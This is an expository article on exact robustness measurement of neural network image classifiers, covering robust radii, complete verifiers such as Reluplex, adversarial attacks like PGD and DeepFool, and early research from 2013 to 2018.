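# What exact robustness measurements revealed about trained neural networks

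## What an exact robust radius is and how to read one

Exact robustness measurement means computing, for one trained neural network and one input, how far the input must change before the network misclassifies it. A slightly changed input that the network misclassifies is called an adversarial example, and in image recognition the change can be too small for a person to notice. Most research on adversarial examples relies on attacks, which search for such inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Since 2017 researchers have also used complete verifiers, which are slower but can compute the exact distance, though mostly for small image classifiers. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

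A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one score, or logit, per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, and softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores is the logit margin. Most of the networks that researchers have measured exactly are built by alternating weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the scores are a linear function of the pixels. The whole network therefore consists of finitely many linear pieces, which makes exact reasoning possible.

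Distance is usually measured as L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The images within L-infinity distance 0.1 of a given image form a box, because all the pixels can change at once, each independently by up to 0.1, as long as their values stay between 0 and 1.

The *robust radius* of a correctly classified input is the distance to its nearest adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) uses "critical epsilon" for the largest distance at which the class provably holds. In theory, the difference between this and the smallest distance at which the class fails to hold is indistinguishable. The *targeted radius* is the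 distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to one chosen wrong class. A ten-class problem has nine targeted radii per image, and the robust radius is the smallest of them. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) computes the robust radius by solving one minimisation per wrong class and keeping the lowest answer.

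*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change up to a distance chosen in advance. The remaining share is the adversarial error. Some papers exclude images that the network misclassifies even when unchanged, which raises the robust accuracy. If a network classifies 96 of 100 images correctly and 90 of those have a radius above 0.1, its robust accuracy at 0.1 is 90% with all images included and about 94% with the misclassified ones excluded.

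A complete verifier determines whether any adversarial example exists within distance ε of an input. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026) notes that complete methods always return a definite answer given enough time, and that a failure of robustness comes with an adversarial example. Binary search turns these answers into a radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which keeps lower and upper bounds on the radius and queries a distance between them. A proof of robustness raises the lower bound to that distance, and an adversarial example lowers the upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds are within a chosen precision of each other. It works because a proof at one distance also covers every smaller distance.

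Methods that take less computation give only one of the two bounds. An attack bounds the radius from above, because the radius can be no larger than the distance to any adversarial example the attack finds. A certificate, meaning a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance, bounds it from below. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) divided the field into these two approaches and warned that the upper bound may be of little use when the attacks are weak. The bounds from fast certificates can be just as loose. Tjeng and colleagues compared certified lower bounds with exact targeted radii over 100 images, using small, ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, a collection of grey-scale handwritten digits. The best L-infinity bound averaged less than half the true value.

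Training methods differ in the same way. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy. Adversarial training uses examples that an attack generates during training, so it minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss around each input. Certified training minimises a provable overestimate of that loss.

### A worked example with two inputs

Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network with two classes. Let g be the lead of the correct class, that is, its score minus the other class's score:

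g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) − 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) − 0.2

At the input (0.6, 0.6), the first unit receives 0.6 and the second −0.1, so the second is inactive and g = 0.6 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.4. The classification holds as long as g stays positive.

Near this input, only the first unit affects g, and g rises at rate 1 in each pixel, so the gradient is (1, 1). Moving downhill therefore lowers both pixels equally. If both fall by t, g falls by 2t and reaches zero at t = 0.2, at the point (0.4, 0.4). This point is on the boundary between the classes, but there is a shorter path to the boundary.

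Raising x₁ by t and lowering x₂ by t keeps the sum of the pixels the same, so the first unit still outputs 0.6. The difference between the pixels grows to 2t, and once t passes 0.05, the second unit, which has a weight of −3, becomes active. Then g = 0.6 − 3(2t − 0.1) − 0.2 = 0.7 − 6t, which reaches zero at t = 7/60, or about 0.117.

To see that no other direction is shorter, write d₁ and d₂ for the changes to the two pixels, each between −t and t, and take the two states of the second unit in turn. (The first unit stays active throughout for any t below 0.3.)

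- If the second unit is inactive, g = 0.4 + d₁ + d₂, which cannot fall below 0.4 − 2t.
- If it is active, g = 0.7 − 2d₁ + 4d₂, which cannot fall below 0.7 − 6t.

Both floors are positive for every t below 7/60, so 7/60 is the robust radius. Many complete verifiers use essentially this method, splitting the problem on units whose state is undecided and bounding each case. But the number of cases can double with every undecided unit, and a real network may have hundreds of such units.

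Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while staying within a set distance of the input. On the same network, with that distance set to 0.15, PGD fails when it starts at the input itself. The second unit is inactive there and contributes nothing to the gradient, so PGD lowers both pixels and ends at (0.45, 0.45), where g = 0.1. But the point (0.75, 0.45) is within the same distance and has g = −0.2.

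Starting from a random point in the square helps. The attack succeeds if it starts where the second unit is already active, which is 2/9 of the square, so one random start works about 22% of the time and at least one of ten works about 92% of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that at least ten random starts have been effective. Random starts can help less in real networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the verifier Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial examples for a small MNIST network. In the worst cases, gradient descent had begun by moving away from them, and taking random steps first did not help much.

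The certification method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which bounds each unit separately. Within distance t, the first unit outputs at least 0.6 − 2t and the second at most 2t − 0.1 (for t above 0.05). Together these give g ≥ 0.7 − 8t, which guarantees the class up to t = 0.0875. This bound is loose because the first unit is lowest when both pixels fall and the second is highest when x₁ rises, and x₁ cannot do both at once. The exact radius is about 0.117, compared with 0.0875 from the certificate and 0.2 from the gradient.

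A binary search with a complete verifier, starting from the interval between 0 and 0.2, would go as follows.

| Distance queried | Lowest g within it | Verifier's answer | Radius now known to lie between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | proof | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | adversarial example | 0.1 and 0.15 |
| 0.125 | −0.05 | adversarial example | 0.1 and 0.125 |
| 0.1125 | 0.025 | proof | 0.1125 and 0.125 |
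| 0.11875 | −0.0125 | adversarial example | 0.1125 and 0.11875 |
| 0.115625 | 0.00625 | proof | 0.115625 and 0.11875 |

### Scale, and comparing many radii

Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. The radius of 0.117 above is about 30 grey levels, and the six queries in the table determine it to within one grey level.

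Verifiers usually let pixel values vary continuously, but *RoBIC* (2021) stresses that an adversarial image is itself an image, so its pixel values are discrete. A radius below 1/255 therefore refers to an adversarial example that an ordinary image file cannot store exactly. For stored images, the true radius can be larger than the continuous one but not smaller.

The robust radius also has an upper limit for images of all but one class. No pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. The network assigns that rectangle to some class, so images of every other class have an adversarial example within 0.5. Only images of that one class can have a larger radius. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses the same fact as a sanity check, since no classifier can beat random guessing when changes of 0.5 are allowed.

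A smaller change is easier to see in some images than in others. According to the same guide, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of up to 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, completely unrecognisable. A radius of 0.1 therefore means rather different things on the two datasets.

Each radius also applies to only one input, so statements about a whole network rest on its robustness distribution, the spread of radii over a set of inputs. Robust accuracy at a given distance is one point on that distribution, the share of inputs whose radius is larger than that distance. To compare two networks image by image, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly the networks rank the images by radius. It ranges from 1 for identical order through 0 for no relation to −1 for reversed order. Because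 it depends only on order, two networks can correlate perfectly even if every radius on one is ten times the radius on the other.

### What "exact" means in practice

An exact radius is accurate only to within the search step and the solver's numerical tolerance, and the step is usually larger. Bosman and colleagues tested MNIST networks at distances 0.002 apart, so they would record a true radius of 0.0035 as 0.003, the largest tested distance at which they could prove robustness. For colour images they used steps of one grey level.

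Troxell and colleagues tested the tolerance by computing exact radii for small networks and then querying verifiers at 0.999 times the radius, where the correct answer is "robust". Several verifiers returned "not robust". For a radius of 0.1, that is an error of about 0.0001, which is far below one grey level and hardly matters for reading a distribution. Troxell and colleagues also found a more serious bug that made one popular verifier label non-robust cases as robust. The developers have since fixed it.

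An exact radius describes the network in ideal arithmetic, and the network that runs on a computer can behave differently because of rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can make a verifier's guarantee false, and gave efficient ways to find inputs that expose this in two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity misled every verifier they tested with networks designed to react to the order and precision of the arithmetic. Because these networks were built to deceive verifiers, the result does not show that ordinarily trained networks often have this problem.

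Timeouts usually matter more than any of this. When a verifier runs out of time or memory at some distance, the search can't narrow the radius further and leaves a wider interval, between the largest distance with a proof and the smallest with an adversarial example. How often this happens varies widely. Bosman and colleagues allowed an hour per query and were left with a wider interval in 61 of 2,301 searches on twelve ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to settle 1,000 radii to within 0.001 on one small MNIST network and finished 185 before the time limit. The two studies used different verifiers and different precision, so comparing these results reveals little about the networks themselves.

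A study's averages also depend on which end of the interval it reports. Carlini and colleagues entered the smallest adversarial distance found before the timeout, which biases their averages over all cases upward, while Bosman and colleagues entered the largest proven distance, which biases theirs downward. Leaving out the unfinished cases can also bias the average, because the images that a verifier settles quickly may not be typical. For that reason, Bosman and colleagues chose not to add images to their CIFAR-10 sample just because a verifier could handle them, even though it could settle few of the original ones.

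## What was believed about adversarial examples before exact measurement, 2013 to 2017

Nearly everything researchers believed about adversarial examples before 2017 came from running attacks. Some of those beliefs were about distance, so exact radii could later confirm or refute them. Others were about properties a radius doesn't measure.

### Rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network that classifies new images well can still misclassify slightly altered copies of them. This contradicted what they called the smoothness assumption, that such a network would handle the altered copies too. They searched for the nearest misclassified image with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, and every time found one that was hard to tell from the original. On one small MNIST network, an average change of 0.058 per pixel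 (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to zero, while random noise almost twice as strong (0.1) caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that this might be because adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets". The examples would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. They added that they didn't know how often adversarial examples appear.

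Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a concrete classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and it is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier scores perfectly on a random test set, but there are errors arbitrarily close to every test number, so its robust radii are all zero. A ReLU network can't behave like this. Its scores change continuously, so if the correct class leads at an image, it also leads throughout some small box around that image. The analogy can therefore hold only loosely, and an exact radius measures the size of that box.

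The pocket idea is also about volume, and two networks with the same radius can differ in how much of the surrounding space is adversarial. In the two-pixel example above, the radius is 0.117, and 1/36 of the square reaching out to distance 0.15 is adversarial. If the score depended on x₁ alone, 1/9 of the square could be adversarial with the same radius.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, probed the volume of adversarial regions more directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to them, and counted how often the label changed. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to move the images completely out of the adversarial region. This is evidence that the adversarial images attacks find are not isolated points. The original images were even more stable under noise,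 and stability varied a lot between images.

Theoretical work has since revived part of the pocket idea. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that the adversarial examples near an image may fill an exponentially small volume, even though random noise is very unlikely to restore the correct classification of an attacked image. Both can hold when the boundary is flat and the space has many dimensions, because random noise almost never moves the original image across the boundary or brings back a point well beyond it.

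### Many small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had thought of them as highly nonlinear. The argument starts from a linear score, w·x, over n pixels. Changing the image by η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising pixels with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

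An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.1 the score changes by 78.4m. No pixel moves by more than a tenth of its range, but the effect is the same as switching about 78 average pixels fully between black and white. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, which is why noise has so little effect. If all the weights also have the same size, the typical change is εm√n, or 2.8m, which is 28 times smaller.

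Goodfellow and colleagues based an attack on this argument, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. When they varied ε along the same direction, the wrong answers occurred in long unbroken stretches, "not in fine pockets". *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* later added similar evidence, reporting that the logit of the wrong class changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

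Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation still changes it by the same proportion. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and it took a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) to make either one misclassify 99% of the digits.

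Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples in the usual sense. The images have 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, so reaching the boundary means turning the right half grey, which anyone can see. The radius is about 0.5 despite the 10,000 dimensions. They concluded that linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and proposed that these arise when the boundary tilts to lie close to the data.

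I think the objection is right about the dimension argument, though it leaves open whether trained networks are nearly linear around their images.

For a linear classifier, the radius is the lead of the correct class divided by mn, so extra pixels shrink it only if the lead doesn't grow in proportion. For a ReLU network, the same division, with the gradient at the image in place of the weights, gives the radius the network would have if it stayed linear up to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, this linear estimate is 0.2, while the true radius is 0.117. Comparing the exact radius with the linear estimate can therefore show how much the bends in a network matter, but the exact radius can't show why the boundary is close, since tilted boundaries and the linear explanation both predict small radii. The dispute continued after this period. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples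 in Machine Learning* (2021) lists networks being "too nonlinear" and "too linear" among several rival explanations, and finds that none offers a simple account that experiments can test.

### Distances from attacks and from constraints

Early studies usually measured robustness as the average distance at which an attack succeeded. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divided the Euclidean length of each change by that of the image and averaged the result over the test set. Their attack treats the network as linear at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the class changes, usually in fewer than three steps. The answer depended heavily on the attack:

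| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |

The smallest number in each row is the most accurate, but the table doesn't show how far below it the true average lies. Attacks of this kind were still improving in 2023, when *Revisiting DeepFool* reported smaller distances than other attacks of its type.

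In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) came closer to exact measurement. They defined the robust radius in L-infinity distance and wrote the network as a set of constraints, with an either-or choice for each ReLU. The full problem was intractable, so they fixed each ReLU in its state at the original image. That leaves a linear program, which took about 1.5 seconds per MNIST image. They also searched only for adversarial examples assigned to the class with the second-highest score at the original image. Both shortcuts can miss closer adversarial examples, so the result is still an upper bound on the robust radius. In the two-pixel example, the method would return the same 0.2 as the gradient.

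Bastani and colleagues summarised the radii with two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of images whose radius is at or below a threshold, and adversarial severity is the average radius among those images. With a threshold of 20 grey levels, the fast gradient sign method found one adversarial example among the 10,000 MNIST test images for their LeNet. L-BFGS gave a frequency of 1.32%, and the linear program gave 7.15%. A CIFAR-10 network with 91% accuracy did far worse, with a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.8 grey levels.

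### Defences that failed the next attack

An attack can fail because a defence has moved the adversarial examples further away, or because it has made them harder to find. Attack results alone don't distinguish these cases, as defensive distillation showed. This defence, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had made the inputs to softmax much larger, which caused standard attacks to fail. After they scaled those inputs down and made two other small changes, their attack got the network to assign the wrong class they had chosen to 96.4% of images.

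Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign examples and cut its error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network may only have learned to resist that attack. Bastani and colleagues checked this by training on one method's examples and measuring with another. Two rounds of training on L-BFGS examples lowered LeNet's adversarial frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear program. Training on the linear program's examples lowered both figures, to 1.12% and 5.03%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on fast gradient sign examples could even reduce robustness as measured with DeepFool.

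Carlini and colleagues described it as open whether training with stronger attacks such as PGD gave resistance to all attacks or only to current ones. The question was pressing by 2018, when attacks had already broken more than half of the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Exact radii can settle it for the images measured. If training has increased the radii, no later attack can find an adversarial example inside them.

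### Whether gradient attacks find nearly the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial training is reliable only if its attack comes close to the worst-case loss. To test whether PGD does, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do significantly better, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

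The MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy at distance 0.3 against one 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against perturbations of up to eight grey levels was 45.8%. These figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and Mądry's team acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Random restarts are poor at ruling out such points, because if only one start in a million leads to one, 100,000 starts will miss it about nine times in ten.

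A complete verifier checks the whole box, so comparing its radius with the attack's distance tests the claim directly. A large gap would mean that a network can withstand PGD without being robust. It wouldn't necessarily refute the conjecture, which is only about what attacks can find with gradients. On one small MNIST network, Carlini and colleagues found an average gap of about 12% for a different gradient attack.

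### Confident predictions and fragile images

The belief that confident predictions lie far from the decision boundary comes from linear classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained that the distance to a linear boundary is the top class's lead in score divided by the size of the weights. With two classes, the divisor is the same for every image, so ranking images by confidence also ranks them by distance. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) called this traditional notion of confidence flawed, because a point can be far from the boundary just by being far from all the data.

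In a ReLU network, the divisor also changes from one linear piece to the next. In the two-pixel example, the input (0.9, 0.7) has a lead of 0.5 and a radius of 0.083, while (0.6, 0.6) has a smaller lead, 0.4, but a larger radius, 0.117. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that low confidence goes with nearness to a boundary in the network's internal feature space, where distances needn't match distances in pixels. Researchers can test whether confidence predicts the pixel radius in trained networks by correlating logit margins with exact radii.

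The assumption that some images are fragile for any network traces back, less directly, to Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. They trained two MNIST networks of different sizes on the same half of the training data, and a third on the other half. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused error rates of 26.2% on the second and 5.9% on the third. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused error rates under 3%.

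Goodfellow and colleagues explained the transfer of adversarial examples by the direction of the change, which similar networks share and which works on many different images. Two networks could share such a direction and still disagree about which images are closest to a boundary, so transfer doesn't show that the images themselves are fragile. Testing that requires measuring exact radii for the same images on several networks, to see whether the images with small radii on one also have small radii on the others.

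## The first exact radii of trained networks, 2017 to 2018

The first radii bounded on both sides by a complete verifier came from a network that advises aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier in *Reluplex* (2017), named it Reluplex, and tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In one version of the system, 45 small networks replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn in either direction.

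Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. It first looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations and bounds, temporarily allowing values that violate the ReLU relation between the two variables. Then it repairs the mismatched pairs one by one. If it has to repair the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit active and one with it inactive. The search ends when it finds values that satisfy every constraint, which give an adversarial example, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves that none exists. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the state of all the others.

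Katz and colleagues picked five inputs arbitrarily and checked one of the networks for adversarial examples within five different distances of each. Two inputs had radii between 0.025 and 0.05, and the other three had none within 0.1. (These inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so their radii aren't comparable with those for images.) Proof time grew quickly with distance. For the slowest input, it was 6 seconds at distance 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It regularly checked the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee correct answers.

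In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) computed exact values for whole networks instead of single inputs. They considered every possible input that a network assigns to a given class with a chosen lead, such as a probability at least 1.1 times that of any other class. Their measure is the smallest total change, summed over the input values, that can push the class out of the top two for at least one of these inputs. For a game-playing network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden units, this was 0.154 at a lead of 1.1 and 1.273 at a lead of 1.7.

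Requiring a larger lead only removes inputs from the comparison, and the minimum over fewer inputs can't be smaller, so the increase is not evidence that confidence predicts robustness. The measure also differs from a robust radius, because a class can lose first place well before it drops to third. For MNIST networks, Cheng and colleagues reported only yes-or-no answers about single images.

### Ninety searches on ten digits

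Carlini and colleagues then used Reluplex on an image classifier to measure the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, which they called the image's "ground truth". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this as "the first work to seriously calculate the exact robustness" of classifiers, and adds that the method is slow and doesn't scale to large networks.

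The classifier had to be tiny for this to work. It has three fully connected layers of 24 units each and about 20,000 weights, and classifies 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues also trained a second version with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. They ran 90 searches per network, looking for the targeted radius towards each of the nine wrong classes for ten arbitrarily chosen test images.

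Each search started from an adversarial example found with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise both the distance and a penalty for not reaching the chosen class. Binary search then took the interval from zero to that example's distance and halved it until it was at most 0.001 wide, or a quarter of a grey level. This takes six queries from a typical starting distance of 0.042 on the ordinary network, and eight from about 0.21 on the adversarially trained network.

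Many of the searches ran out of time, so the averages over all 90 are upper bounds.

| Network and searches counted | Mean attack distance | Mean distance after the search | Average improvement on the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
| Adversarially trained, 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

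On the ordinary network, the mean targeted radius over the finished searches was 0.038, or about 10 grey levels, so any adversarial "pockets" for the target classes typically begin about that far from the image. This is far less than the noise of 0.3 through which people can often still read a digit.

The 38 finished searches are probably not typical of the 90. The averages imply that the attack distance was about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished searches, nearly twice the 0.042 in the finished ones. Reluplex seems to have finished mostly where an adversarial example was close, so 0.038 probably understates the mean distance over all 90. The other figure, 0.061, may overstate it, because the unfinished searches had improved on the attack by only about 2% on average when they stopped. The published averages alone allow a mean as low as 0.016, if the true distances in the unfinished searches were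 all close to zero, but that is very unlikely.

A mean over targets also overstates the robust radius, which depends only on the nearest wrong class. Suppose a 4 is 0.02 away from being classified as a 9 and 0.06 away from each of the other eight classes. Its mean targeted radius is about 0.056, but its robust radius is 0.02. The size of the overstatement depends on how unequal the nine distances are, which can't be determined from an average over all the searches. But since an image's smallest radius can't exceed the mean of its nine, the mean robust radius of the ten images is at most 0.061, whatever the unfinished searches would have found.

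Carlini and colleagues also measured L1 distance, the sum of the changes to all the pixels. Reluplex could not handle absolute values directly, so they wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that had only 72. On the ordinary network, only 6 of the 90 searches finished, too few for them to draw any conclusion. On the adversarially trained network, 64 finished, with a mean distance of 6.36, the same total change as turning about six pixels from black to white.

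### Whether the digits force the radii to be small

Small radii would be unavoidable if images of different digits were close together. If two images of different digits are a distance d apart, the point halfway between them is d/2 from both, and a classifier can assign it to only one class. So a classifier that is right about both images cannot have a radius above d/2 on both.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are. In MNIST, the two closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart in L-infinity distance, and the closest test and training images of different classes are 0.812 apart. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding distances are 0.212 and 0.220.

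They also proved that such a gap is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Their classifier assigns each point to the class of the nearest image. Each training image is at least 0.737 from every image of another class, so if it moves by less than half that distance, it is still closer to its original position than to any of those images, and its label can't change. Every training image therefore has a radius of at least about 0.37, or 94 grey levels. This is nearly ten times the mean of 0.038 from the finished searches, and about six times the upper bound of 0.061.

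This rules out the simplest explanation for small radii, that the classes in the dataset nearly touch. It is much weaker evidence about what a network could learn, mainly because L-infinity distance records only the largest single pixel difference. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that this difference is nearly always close to 1 between two images in a dataset. Two 7s written by different people usually differ completely in at least one pixel, just as a 7 and a 1 do. A new digit could therefore be about as far from the training images of its own class as from those of other classes. The constructed classifier would be perfectly robust on the images that define it but might be poor at recognising new ones.

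The closest distance also depends on the number of images compared. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a minimum distance of 0.88 among 10,000 MNIST images, compared with 0.737 among the 60,000 training images. More digits would presumably include closer pairs. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee a perfectly robust classifier for the full distribution of digits, but argue that close pairs must be rare because the test set contains none.

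In L1 distance, which adds up the changes to every pixel, the guaranteed radius still exceeds the measured distances, but by a smaller margin. In the same comparison of 10,000 images, the closest pair from different classes is 19.16 apart, so the construction guarantees a radius of about 9.6. Over all 90 searches, Carlini and colleagues found a mean L1 distance of at most 7.5 on the ordinary network and 8.1 on the adversarially trained one. The true mean for the ordinary network could be far below 7.5, because 84 of its 90 searches didn't finish.

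The adversarially trained network is better evidence than either distance. It has the same architecture as the ordinary network and classifies the same digits, but its mean targeted radius over the finished searches was 0.193, so neither the data nor the network's size forced the ordinary network's radii to be as small as they were. The main reservation is that Carlini and colleagues reported accuracy only for the ordinary network. If adversarial training made the second network less accurate, the comparison doesn't show that a network as accurate as the ordinary one could have radii that large.

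The data are still relevant. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* measured the Euclidean gap between classes in several altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Versions with wider gaps generally gave higher robust accuracy, but there were exceptions, and the gap could not fully explain the differences in robustness.

### How close the attack came

Exact distances also showed how far an attack fell short of the optimum. On both networks, the finished searches found adversarial examples that were on average 11.6% closer than those from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The difference is about one grey level for the ordinary network (0.042 compared with 0.038) and between four and five for the adversarially trained network. The lower average of 6.0% for all 90 searches on the ordinary network is a poor measure of the attack, because 52 of those searches stopped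 before they could improve much on their starting point.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Carlini and colleagues found many cases in which the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's best one, even on such a small network. When the attack greatly overestimated the distance from an image to one wrong class, it often did the same for many other classes. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's.

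In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a local minimum farther from the original image. When Carlini and colleagues moved the image a small step towards the nearest example before starting, gradient descent found that example much more often. This shows that gradient descent had failed because of where it started, as in the two-pixel example. An ordinary attacker can't take this step, because it requires already knowing the nearest adversarial example.

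Because the searches are clustered by image, the effective sample is smaller than the number of searches. If the attack's failures tend to occur together on the same image, 90 searches on ten images provide little more information about the failure rate than ten independent searches would. A single image of a 9 on which the attack does poorly can noticeably shift the average.

Six years later, Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They used Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to compute exact distances for 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained three architectures in three ways. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They allowed any wrong class, so these distances are robust radii, not distances to a chosen class. The table shows how much each attack's distance exceeded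 the exact one, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Nearest example from seven methods | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No attack was reliably the best. DeepFool came closest on CIFAR-10 but did worse than PGD and Carlini–Wagner on MNIST. Taking the nearest example found by any of seven methods (the four in the table, two other attacks and random noise) removed most of the error, which suggests that different attacks do poorly on different images. The distance to that example was within one grey level of the exact distance for about 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images.

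Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do significantly better than PGD. Measured by distance, DeepFool clearly did better on the CIFAR-10 networks, but the conjecture was about the loss at a fixed distance. The distances on these networks were also so short that even PGD was within one grey level of the exact distance for 77% of the images. For most practical purposes, the early belief that good gradient attacks usually come close to the nearest adversarial example held up, at least on small networks like these.

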